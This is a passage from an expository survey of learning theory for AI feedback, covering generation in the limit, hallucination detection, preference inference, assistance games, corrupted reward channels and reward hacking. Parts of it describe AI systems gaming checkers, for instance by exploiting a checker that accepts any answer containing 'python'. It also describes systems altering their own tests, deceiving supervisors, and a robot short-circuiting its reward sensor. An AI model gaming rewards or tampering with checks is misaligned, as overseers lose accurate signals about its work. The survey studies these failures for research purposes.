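Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that the tension is unavoidable for a large class of models, including those that predict the next token. If no learner can identify the languages in a collection from correct examples, no such model can learn to produce everything valid and nothing invalid. To see why, suppose a model eventually produced exactly the valid discount codes, and we could check whether it would ever produce a given code. We could then check the smallest code that hasn't appeared among the examples, and guess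 "every number" if the model would produce it and "every number except this one" if not. These guesses would eventually be right, but we have just seen that no learner can achieve that.

Negative examples remove the obstacle for every countable collection, because the learner can use them to identify the language and then generate from all of it.

Many systems also don't need complete coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues recount that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that, for every countable collection of languages, uses only correct examples and covers at least half of the true language in the limit. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the examples can make up the other half and repeating them doesn't count. A programmer who wants one working function doesn't need a model that can produce all of them, but a doctor who wants a list of all the known side effects of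 a drug does need complete coverage.

### Can a program detect hallucinations?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats a language as the set of true statements in some possible world. Its detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether a model would produce a given statement. At each step, the detector outputs a verdict on whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some step on.

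They proved that such a detector exists for a countable collection exactly when a learner can identify the languages from correct examples. One direction is simple because a detector that has identified the true language can compare the model's output with it. For the other direction, the learner treats each candidate language as a model and runs the detector on it. The examples eventually rule out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector eventually flags those that contain a false one. The learner therefore eventually settles on the first candidate that passes both tests, which is the true language.

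The discount codes are therefore an impossible case. A model that produces every number hallucinates exactly when at least one code is invalid. An adversary can hold back one code at a time, as before, and make the detector report a hallucination again and again, although every code is valid. Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold for examples drawn at random, so the adversary isn't essential.

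If the detector instead gets a true-or-false label for every possible statement, detection becomes possible for all countable collections. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model would produce. Until then it reports none.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its output. That support is limited because the labels in their result eventually cover every possible statement, while people rate only a tiny sample. Finitely many labels may be enough to show that the model hallucinates, but they can't show that it doesn't unless the candidates are unusually restricted. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and whether it can still work when some are wrong.

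The negative result is also about judging all of a model's possible outputs as a whole. A program can still look up whether a particular cited paper exists, which is usually more useful to someone reading the citation.

### Asking questions

A tool-using system can choose an output and test it instead of waiting for labels. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that a learner can identify the true language in any countable collection if it can ask at every step whether a string of its choice belongs to the language. The learner asks about each possible string in turn and guesses the first candidate that fits all the answers. Every wrong candidate differs from the true language on some string, which the learner eventually asks about.

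They also prove that asking a fixed number of questions doesn't expand what a learner can eventually generate. Instead of asking whether a string is valid, the learner can assume it isn't unless it has already appeared among the examples. Every valid string eventually appears, so these assumptions eventually become correct.

The theorem does not address how long the learner takes, so a few questions can still help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. The next string could have odd length no matter how many even-length strings the learner has seen, so no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess. One question about any odd-length string shows which candidate is correct.

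None of these learners is guaranteed to know when it has stopped making mistakes. Mansouri and colleagues study learners that must eventually certify their output by naming an infinite set of strings that is certain to be valid given everything they have seen. They prove that no learner can do this for some collections, even with unlimited questions, including some collections that a learner can identify from correct examples alone.

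The discount codes don't allow it either. Suppose that every code is valid and the learner has tested a million of them. Any other code could still be the invalid one, so the learner can vouch only for codes it has already tested or seen. If one code is invalid, by contrast, a single test can reveal it, and the learner can then vouch for all the rest. Finding a mistake may take one question, while no finite number can show that there are none. (The system could still test each code just before using it, if testing is harmless.)

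### Few questions, but how much computing?

In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) studied a learner that gets examples from some source and can ask whether any given output is valid, for instance by running a compiler on it. They worked out how many such questions the learner must ask to fit the examples almost as well as the best fully valid model in a given family, while rarely producing invalid output.

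If the learner must return a model from that family, it may need exponentially many questions. Suppose the examples are all 0, and each model in the family produces 0 half the time and one other number the rest of the time. Only one of these other numbers is valid. With a billion possibilities, the learner may have to test nearly all of them to find the right model. A model that always produces 0 is valid and fits the examples perfectly, but the learner can't return it because it isn't in the family.

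When the learner may go outside the family, the following method works:

1. Find the model in the family that best fits the examples and can't produce any output already known to be invalid.
2. Draw a sample of outputs from it and ask about each one.
3. If they are all valid, return the model. Otherwise add the invalid outputs to the list and go back to the first step.
4. If this hasn't finished after a set number of rounds, pick one of the earlier models at random. Release an output from it only if a later model could also have produced that output, and otherwise substitute one known to be valid.

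The number of questions grows in proportion to

$$\frac{M^2 \log |Q|}{\varepsilon_1^2\, \varepsilon_2},$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of models in the family, $M$ is the largest possible penalty for a bad fit, $\varepsilon_1$ is how much worse than the best valid model the fit may be, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the permitted share of invalid output. Squaring the number of models only doubles the number of questions.

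Hanneke and colleagues show that the method runs in polynomial time if the first step counts as a single operation, but for a large neural network that step could take an enormous amount of computation. For a version of the problem that compares the learner with models that are sometimes invalid, their method needs only polynomially many questions, but they don't know whether a fast method exists. So even when a theorem shows that a modest amount of feedback is enough, the problem may still take too much computation to solve in practice.

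A good starting point can also greatly reduce the number of questions. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) considers families in which every model that fits well already produces valid output at least a fixed share of the time. Its bound for these families lacks the factor $1/\varepsilon_1^2$, which is 10,000 when $\varepsilon_1$ is 1%. This assumption seems closer to current coding models, whose programs usually compile.

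### Feedback that is wrong, late or missing

All of the positive results above rely on correct feedback. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. For 28.5% of sampled programming tasks, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Some language models acting as judges approved a response consisting only of a colon.

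A single wrong label can make identification impossible again. Suppose at most one label in the whole series is wrong, and the learner sees code 5 labelled invalid. Either code 5 is invalid or this label is the mistake. If every other code is valid, the learner will never find out which. It can still produce valid codes by avoiding 5.

Asking again helps if the errors are random. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of nine answers is wrong less than one time in a thousand. But a unit test that misses a bug will usually miss it every time.

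Generation is more robust to errors in the examples. It remains possible for every countable collection if finitely many examples are wrong, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) recounts. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) extended this to infinitely many wrong examples, provided they are rare enough. But Bai and colleagues proved that for some uncountable collections, a single wrong example makes generation impossible. There is less theory about wrong answers to a learner's own questions. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves guarantees for programs that learn to check reasoning from feedback on their mistakes, but leaves noisy human feedback to future work.

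Training experiments show the same difference between random and repeatable errors. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a correct response is more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

As long as $J$ is positive, training still pushes the model in the right direction, only more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. The model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

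A high score after training on noisy feedback may not mean the model learned from that feedback, though. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained on unit tests reached a peak score of 0.892 when the tests' false-positive and false-negative rates were both 5%, and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50%, correct and incorrect programs were equally likely to pass, so the model can't have learned from the results which programs were correct. Most of the 0.781 probably reflects what the model could do before this training.

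Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In another experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The checker never changed during this experiment, and a system that can alter its checker raises further problems.

Delayed feedback does not affect a theorem about what happens in the limit, because the learner can catch up later, but in practice an agent can delete a user's files by mistake before anyone objects.

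A coding agent gets feedback on a missing bracket within seconds, but it may never get feedback on a rounding error that adds a cent to every invoice. If developers count silence as approval, they label each unnoticed mistake as correct, and they mislabel the same kind of mistake every time. If they ignore silence, the agent has no negative examples of that kind, much like a learner given one of Gold's texts. More complaints from the same users won't fix this, so someone has to check a sample of the outputs that nobody complained about.

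## Can a system learn what people value by asking them?

A failed test shows that a program is wrong, if the test is right. A user's complaint is harder to interpret, because it may reflect what the user values, but it may also come from a misunderstanding, a bad mood or a habit of complaining. To learn someone's values from what they do and say, a system needs some account of how those values lead to that behaviour.

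*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person values, because any behaviour is consistent with any values, given a suitable theory of how the person makes decisions. The proof also applies to asking questions, because answers are behaviour too. But questions become very useful if the system starts with some ordinary assumptions about people, such as that they usually try to get what they want. Language models learn many such assumptions from human writing. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that behaviour by itself can't justify the assumptions.

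### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality, including biases and forgetfulness. Suppose Ida takes the stairs to her fourth-floor office every day, although the building has a lift. If $\pi$ is her policy, a pair is compatible with her behaviour when $p(R) = \pi$.

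The observer in the theorem has an advantage because it already knows $\pi$ perfectly. It can predict what Ida would do in any situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. It only has to split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward function.

According to Theorem 1, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there exists a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So Ida's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function at all. (Armstrong and Mindermann add, using earlier work on corrupted rewards, that acting on a wrong guess could be very costly.)

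Lemma 6 lists three pairs that fit any policy:

$$(p_g, R_\pi), \qquad (-p_g, -R_\pi), \qquad (p_\pi, 0).$$

Here $p_g$ is a "greedy" planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A minus sign before a planner means that it treats every reward as its opposite, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The planner $p_\pi$ ignores rewards and always returns $\pi$, so it works even when every reward is zero. Applied to Ida's choice, the three pairs are:

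| | Reward for stairs | Reward for lift | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes exercise | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Hates exercise | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Cares about nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes the stairs regardless |

The pair in the first row looks sensible for a single choice, but $R_\pi$ covers everything Ida does. If she leaves her keys at home, she gets a point for that too, so the pair treats all of her mistakes as goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because nobody would accept them as an account of a real person.

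Suppose that $(p, R)$ describes Ida accurately, with realistic biases and wishes. Then $(-p, -R)$ predicts exactly the same behaviour, because $-p(-R) = p(R)$. This second account is absurd, since it describes someone who wants the opposite of everything Ida wants and fails to get it as reliably as Ida gets what she wants.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This principle, called Occam's razor, might seem to rule out the perverse Ida. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue that the degenerate pairs do very well by this measure:

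1. Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that is compatible with $\pi$, and the shortest program that outputs it.
2. Add an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$. The program now produces $\pi$.
3. Add a few more lines that turn $\pi$ into one of the degenerate pairs. For $(p_\pi, 0)$, for example, they have to define a planner that always returns $\pi$ and a reward function that is always zero.
4. The resulting program is only slightly longer than the original, so the degenerate pair is nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

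Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ takes even less, since the program only needs two minus signs.

How much this proves depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the true pair, while every other pair needed a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their formal results to languages in which the conversions above add at most $c$ bits, and they call a language reasonable if $c$ is intuitively small. Under a simplicity rule that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, a ten-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. So Ida and her perverse twin can have "comparable complexity" without being equally probable, and the argument doesn't show which is more probable.

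They also conjecture, rather than prove, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A realistic planner has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person may change their mind about which choice was rational. A reasonable pair contains this information and $\pi$ doesn't. The conjecture seems very plausible, but even if it were false, the negated pair would still be a problem.

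Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* presents the argument for a general audience. In his introduction to that post, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models. The original paper does extend the proof to complexity measures that also count running time. Penalising only complicated rewards doesn't help either, because $(p_\pi, 0)$ has the simplest possible reward function. Penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one.

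A commenter on the post objects that a few obvious constraints might be enough. For example, someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, surely didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong replies that such examples eliminate the pairs in the proof but leave a vast number of others, many of them simpler than the true one. The theorem shows that one very general assumption, simplicity, isn't enough. It doesn't show how many specific assumptions would be, so it doesn't settle this disagreement.

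### An answer is another action

The system now asks Ida whether she likes taking the stairs, and she says yes. If she likes exercise and picks the highest reward, "yes" is the honest answer and earns her 1. If she hates exercise and picks the lowest reward, she says "yes" because it earns her −1. If she cares about nothing, she says "yes" because her planner always returns that answer, just as it always returns taking the stairs. Her answer fits all three explanations, and so would her answer if the system asked whether she was telling the truth.

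Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers conversations because a situation in it can include everything that has happened so far. Ida's policy therefore specifies how she would answer every possible question, and an observer that knows the policy already knows those answers. The theorem doesn't depend on the no-interaction assumption, so it still applies to a system that can interact with her.

This is different from the discount codes in the previous section, where each label was correct by assumption. Here the system has to decide what Ida's "yes" is evidence of. Let $h$ be any record of her actions and answers. Since $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ give every such record the same probability,

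$$\frac{P(p, R \mid h)}{P(-p, -R \mid h)} = \frac{P(p, R)}{P(-p, -R)}.$$

Asking a thousand questions doesn't change the odds between the ordinary Ida and her perverse twin. If the system starts out considering the ordinary Ida a million times more likely, it will still do so afterward. Once it assumes she is the ordinary Ida, it can ask whether she takes the stairs for the exercise or because the lift is slow, and her answer is strong evidence.

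Other cases are harder because both explanations are plausible. Suppose Jonas takes the lift every day but tells a fitness app that he wants to take the stairs. He may want the exercise and lack the willpower, or he may prefer comfort and say what sounds respectable. The app will send him reminders if it relies on what he says, but not if it relies on what he does. Asking him whether he means it may not settle the question, because he could again say what sounds respectable.

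Examining how a person makes decisions might help reveal what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his hand is better. If Alice were a program, we might learn from her code whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confident manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But human brains have no named variables, and even with code, this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest.

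How much of this matters depends on how the answers are used. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the judgments of people who rate a model's output. They can extend the designers' own judgments, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority. If Jonas's request for reminders has authority, the app can send them without working out what he values deep down. But it still has to understand the request. "Remind me to take the stairs" presumably doesn't apply on the day he breaks his leg, and the app can only infer this if it has some idea of what he wants.

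### Ambiguities that more data removes

Researchers knew that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous long before this theorem. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell analysed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and they assumed that the behaviour was optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

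$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

$P_a$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, $P_\pi$ gives them under the policy, and $\gamma$ is the weight on future rewards. The inequality means that the person never gains by taking action $a$ once and then returning to the policy. Many reward functions satisfy it, and one that is zero everywhere satisfies it for any policy.

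Amin and Singh separate two causes of this ambiguity. One is the choice of units. Multiplying all of Ida's rewards by ten, or adding five to each, would never change what she does, so it doesn't matter that no data can detect it. The other is a lack of variety in the data. Ida may take the stairs for exercise or because the lift is slow, and her behaviour in this building is the same either way. If the landlord installed a faster lift, we would expect her to keep taking the stairs in the first case but not in the second.

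They show that an experimenter who can redesign the environment at will needs surprisingly few experiments:

1. Give the person a choice between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Keep the preferred state from each pair and repeat until only the best one remains. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds until the person is almost indifferent. These odds reveal how good the state is on a scale from 0 to 1.

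The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,000 states, fewer than 30 experiments are enough to find every reward to within 1%.

Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. An agent that always walks to square $x$ might also like square $y$, which is on the way. Walls that make the route to $x$ long and the route to $y$ short can reveal this. Later work requires even less variety in the environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for a standard model of a somewhat random agent, two sufficiently different environments typically determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a given set of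 experts and environments is enough.

A tool-using system can easily collect this kind of data by offering a user different options and seeing which one they take. But all of these results assume that the observer knows how the person chooses. If someone always picked the worst option, nothing in the data would look wrong, but Amin and Singh's procedure would report the exact reverse of that person's rewards, with the best state scored 0 and the worst scored 1.

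The same thing happens with people who choose somewhat at random. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, gives action $a$ in situation $s$ the probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(s,b)}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. Suppose Ida now takes the stairs on 73% of days. If $\beta = 1$, the stairs are worth 1 more to her than the lift. If $\beta = 2$, they are worth only 0.5 more, and if $\beta = -1$, they are worth 1 less. Only the product $\beta R$ affects her behaviour, so watching her for longer gives a more precise estimate of the 73% but doesn't reveal the sign of $\beta$.

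### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume a sensible model of the person that is wrong in its details, and no one seriously proposes a negative $\beta$. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible under each of the standard models, and how far real behaviour can depart from a model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They don't expect anyone to eliminate such departures, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because that would require a complete model of how preferences lead to behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of psychology.

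Suppose that climbing the stairs takes Jonas 1 unit of effort now and brings him 1.5 units of health later, and that he gives anything in the future half weight. In the lobby, the climb is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$ to him, so he takes the lift. The evening before, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so the climb is worth $0.5 \times (1.5 - 1) = 0.25$ and he plans to take the stairs. An observer who sees only the lift rides, and assumes that Jonas weighs present and future equally, wrongly concludes that he values the health benefit at less than 1 unit. If the system asks him, he will give one answer in the evening and another in the lobby, so it also needs a view about which answer to believe.

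In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same two researchers find that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, and their longer paper cites an empirical study in which better models of the person led to smaller errors. Errors in the reward also don't matter if a system only needs to imitate Jonas and the wrong reward function still predicts the right behaviour.

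People's behaviour also changes as they learn. Someone who orders a dish once and never again may have been finding out whether they liked it. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that tried to model people's imperfections assumed that a person's policy stays fixed over time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether reward functions can represent human preferences at all, partly because people construct some of their preferences when they have to choose. If Jonas has no settled view about the stairs until the app asks him, the app can't discover a preference he already had.

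### Assistance games

Researchers have also built uncertainty about the reward into the system itself. In an assistance game, a person and a machine try to maximise the same reward function, which depends on a quantity $\theta$ that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea under the name in its title. If the paper's robot learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it aims for that person to have coffee, rather than adopting the desire as its own.

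In one of their examples, the person makes two items of office supplies, and then the robot makes many more. The robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. Fifty of each is therefore always worth 50, while 90 paperclips are worth $90\theta$.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two of them. A robot that initially considered every value of $\theta$ equally likely would then infer that $\theta$ is above 0.5, averaging 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, doing a task as well as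 possible isn't the best way to teach a machine what one wants.

The game also gives the robot a reason to ask. If it knows nothing about $\theta$, its best choice is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it could learn $\theta$ exactly before choosing, its output would be worth about 67.8 on average. It should therefore ask whenever getting a complete answer would subtract less than 17.8 from that value, even though nobody has programmed it to ask questions.

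Until recently, researchers could solve only assistance games with around ten or fewer possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to both learn, over repeated interactions, to do nearly as well as possible.

Assistance games work because they assume that the person knows $\theta$ and acts on it in a way that the machine can interpret. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the first part explicitly: the human knows the true goal, and the robot must infer it. The second part enters through Bayes' rule. After seeing action $a$, the robot updates its beliefs by

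$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta),$$

and $P(a \mid \theta)$ is a model of how the person turns rewards into actions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it is the planner. An assistance game treats the reward as unknown but takes the planner as given, so it doesn't contradict their theorem. If the robot also had to learn the planner from scratch, it could never tell a person who wants paperclips from one who wants staples and always chooses badly.

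It is reasonable to assume that people buying office supplies know what they want and how the machine will interpret what they say. It is much less reasonable to assume this of someone choosing their first pension, who may not know what they want, or of people who may misjudge how the machine will interpret them.

### Assumptions learned from text

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the missing beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't derive from behaviour and simplicity alone.

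Armstrong later suggested in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that machines could get these assumptions from human writing. Stuart Russell had questioned the theorem's practical importance, arguing that it would be ridiculous to suppose Garry Kasparov was trying to lose, and failed, when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong replied that he had tried to lose to his young daughter at chess, and had sometimes failed. When Armstrong described a weak move by Kasparov against Deep Blue to the language model GPT-3, it answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was Kasparov's daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her.

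This is a good practical answer to the theorem, but it still needs an assumption that behaviour alone can't supply. Human writing is behaviour, and a model trained on it can predict that most people would say Ida likes exercise. To conclude that she does like exercise, the system's designers have to assume that what people ordinarily say about one another's aims is roughly true. That assumption takes one sentence to state, but it brings in far more detail about human biases and wishes than anyone could write down by hand. It also rules out the perverse Ida, because hardly anyone would describe her that way.

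Several recent systems use language models like this. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system that watches someone walk towards one of several restaurants, some of which may be closed. The language model proposes what the person might prefer and predicts what they would do in each case, and the system uses Bayes' rule to compare these predictions with the person's route. It reached sensible conclusions about the person's preferences. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar method to a robot and a person who build something together while seeing it from different sides. The robot updates its estimate of the person's goal when the person places or removes a piece, confirms something or sends a message. The language model supplies the planner in both systems,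 so the results show that its assumptions are useful for simple tasks with a short list of possible goals.

Other results suggest that models can misread behaviour. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. They said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people prefer the Tenit itself, because 12 is more than 11, but the models still favoured the Tenit in their own later choices. In another experiment, the models read research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported, the more the models displayed, even though the texts described it as a bias.

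This evidence is weaker than it looks because both models are old and the experiments measured the models' own choices, not what they would infer about someone else. The prompt about currencies also included the wording that people "tend to treat them differently", which hints at a real preference. Still, a system that can't tell a bias from a preference when the text labels it as a bias may have trouble doing so for Jonas.

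Reward models provide more direct evidence. Developers train these models on people's comparisons of answers, then use them to score new answers automatically. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the usual method treats the preferences people express as a reflection of what they intend. The paper tries to recover the preferences they would express without bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted. If people tend to pick the longer of two answers, their choices alone can't show whether they value length or mistake it for quality.

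The assumptions also vary from one model to another. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on identical preference data kept some of the differences in values between the Llama and Gemma language models they started from. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a test in which each of ten leading reward models scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to a question about values. Similarly trained models gave noticeably different scores. When two models interpret the same person's choices differently, those choices can't determine which model is right, so someone has to decide which assumptions to trust.

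Text helps most with familiar situations. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Ben, who picks a pizza with anchovies. A system that has learned he hates anchovies can infer that he made a mistake and ask him before the order goes through. The paper also argues that values are highly contextual and don't follow from a few principles, so they are hard to extend to unprecedented outcomes. Ben may have no settled view about a situation that nobody has faced, and other people's writing may contain little about it.

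## Do reward-learning limits survive when the system can act on its feedback?

Even a system that understands what people want in general needs feedback on how well it is doing. This feedback is often a score from a person, a test or another model. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by trial and error to get a higher score, called the reward. If some bad behaviour scores too high, training may lead the system to that behaviour.

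One limit on learning from faulty scores disappears when the system can get a second opinion, as many tool-using systems can. Other limits remain, because a simplified score can still rank a worse behaviour above a better one. Tools make this problem worse by giving a system ways to change the tests and the people that score it. When a system affects several people who want different things, even perfect feedback from all of them doesn't settle what it should do.

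### A reward that may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward of a state, $\dot{R}(s)$, from the reward that the system observes there:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

The function $C_s$ describes how state $s$ distorts the reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there. $C_s$ can also represent the distortion caused by a bug in a scoring program or by a supervisor whom the system has deceived.

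They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward a system gets than it could have got by knowing the truth from the start. They prove that if every true reward function and every distortion is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Suppose the robot has 100 hours to divide between standing in the shower and baking cakes. It observes a reward of 1 for each hour in the shower and 0 for each hour of baking. These readings are correct in one possible world and reversed in another, where baking is worth 1 and showering is worth 0. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds. If it spends $k$ hours in the shower, it loses $100 - k$ in the first world and $k$ in the second, so it loses at least 50 in one of them, compared with 100 for the worst possible policy.

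The general proof is the same. For every world there is a mirror image in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the distortion hides the change. A policy's true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the number of steps, so it can't do well in both. (Ida and her perverse twin posed a similar problem.)

An agent can perform badly even if most of its reward readings are right. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupt and good rewards are common, and prove that two standard kinds of agent can still have nearly the largest possible regret. One of these agents tries to maximise the true reward, but it learns about each state only from that state, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's high reading is wrong.

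### A second opinion from elsewhere

The remedy is to let the system learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. Suppose a robot knows that at most one room gives corrupt readings. In the shower, it observes that showering is worth 1. In the kitchen, someone tells it that showering is worth 0. One of the two rooms must be corrupt, but the robot can't tell which. If it then hears in the hall that showering is worth 0, it can conclude that the shower is corrupt, because otherwise both the kitchen and the hall would have to be. If it had known from the start that the kitchen was reliable, it could have concluded this without the hall's reading.

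Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. Let $q$ be the largest possible number of corrupt states. If the system can learn about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, it can work out all the true rewards in finite expected time. Its average regret per step then falls to zero.

A coding agent that doubts a test result can often read the specification, run the program itself or ask a user. But the theorem helps only if these sources don't share the same mistake. Without a limit on corruption, the original impossibility result applies again, because the system can't tell whether no source is corrupt or all of them are corrupt in a consistent way. Assistance games may also provide too few sources, since a person's actions mostly carry information about states that the system could soon reach.

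If no second source is available, the system can at least optimise less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that picks at random among states with high observed rewards instead of going to the state with the highest. This works because the agent is unlikely to hit the few corrupt states by chance. Its average regret is at most about 6% of the maximum reward when at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, good rewards are common, and the agent can stay in any state.

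### When is a simplified reward safe?

Even a score that works exactly as its designers intended may leave something out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise such a proxy, meaning a reward function that stands in for the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

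$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other looks like an improvement by one measure and a deterioration by the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The kitchen is worth only 1, so leaving it out can't outweigh a room that the proxy counts.

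This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose that one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom:

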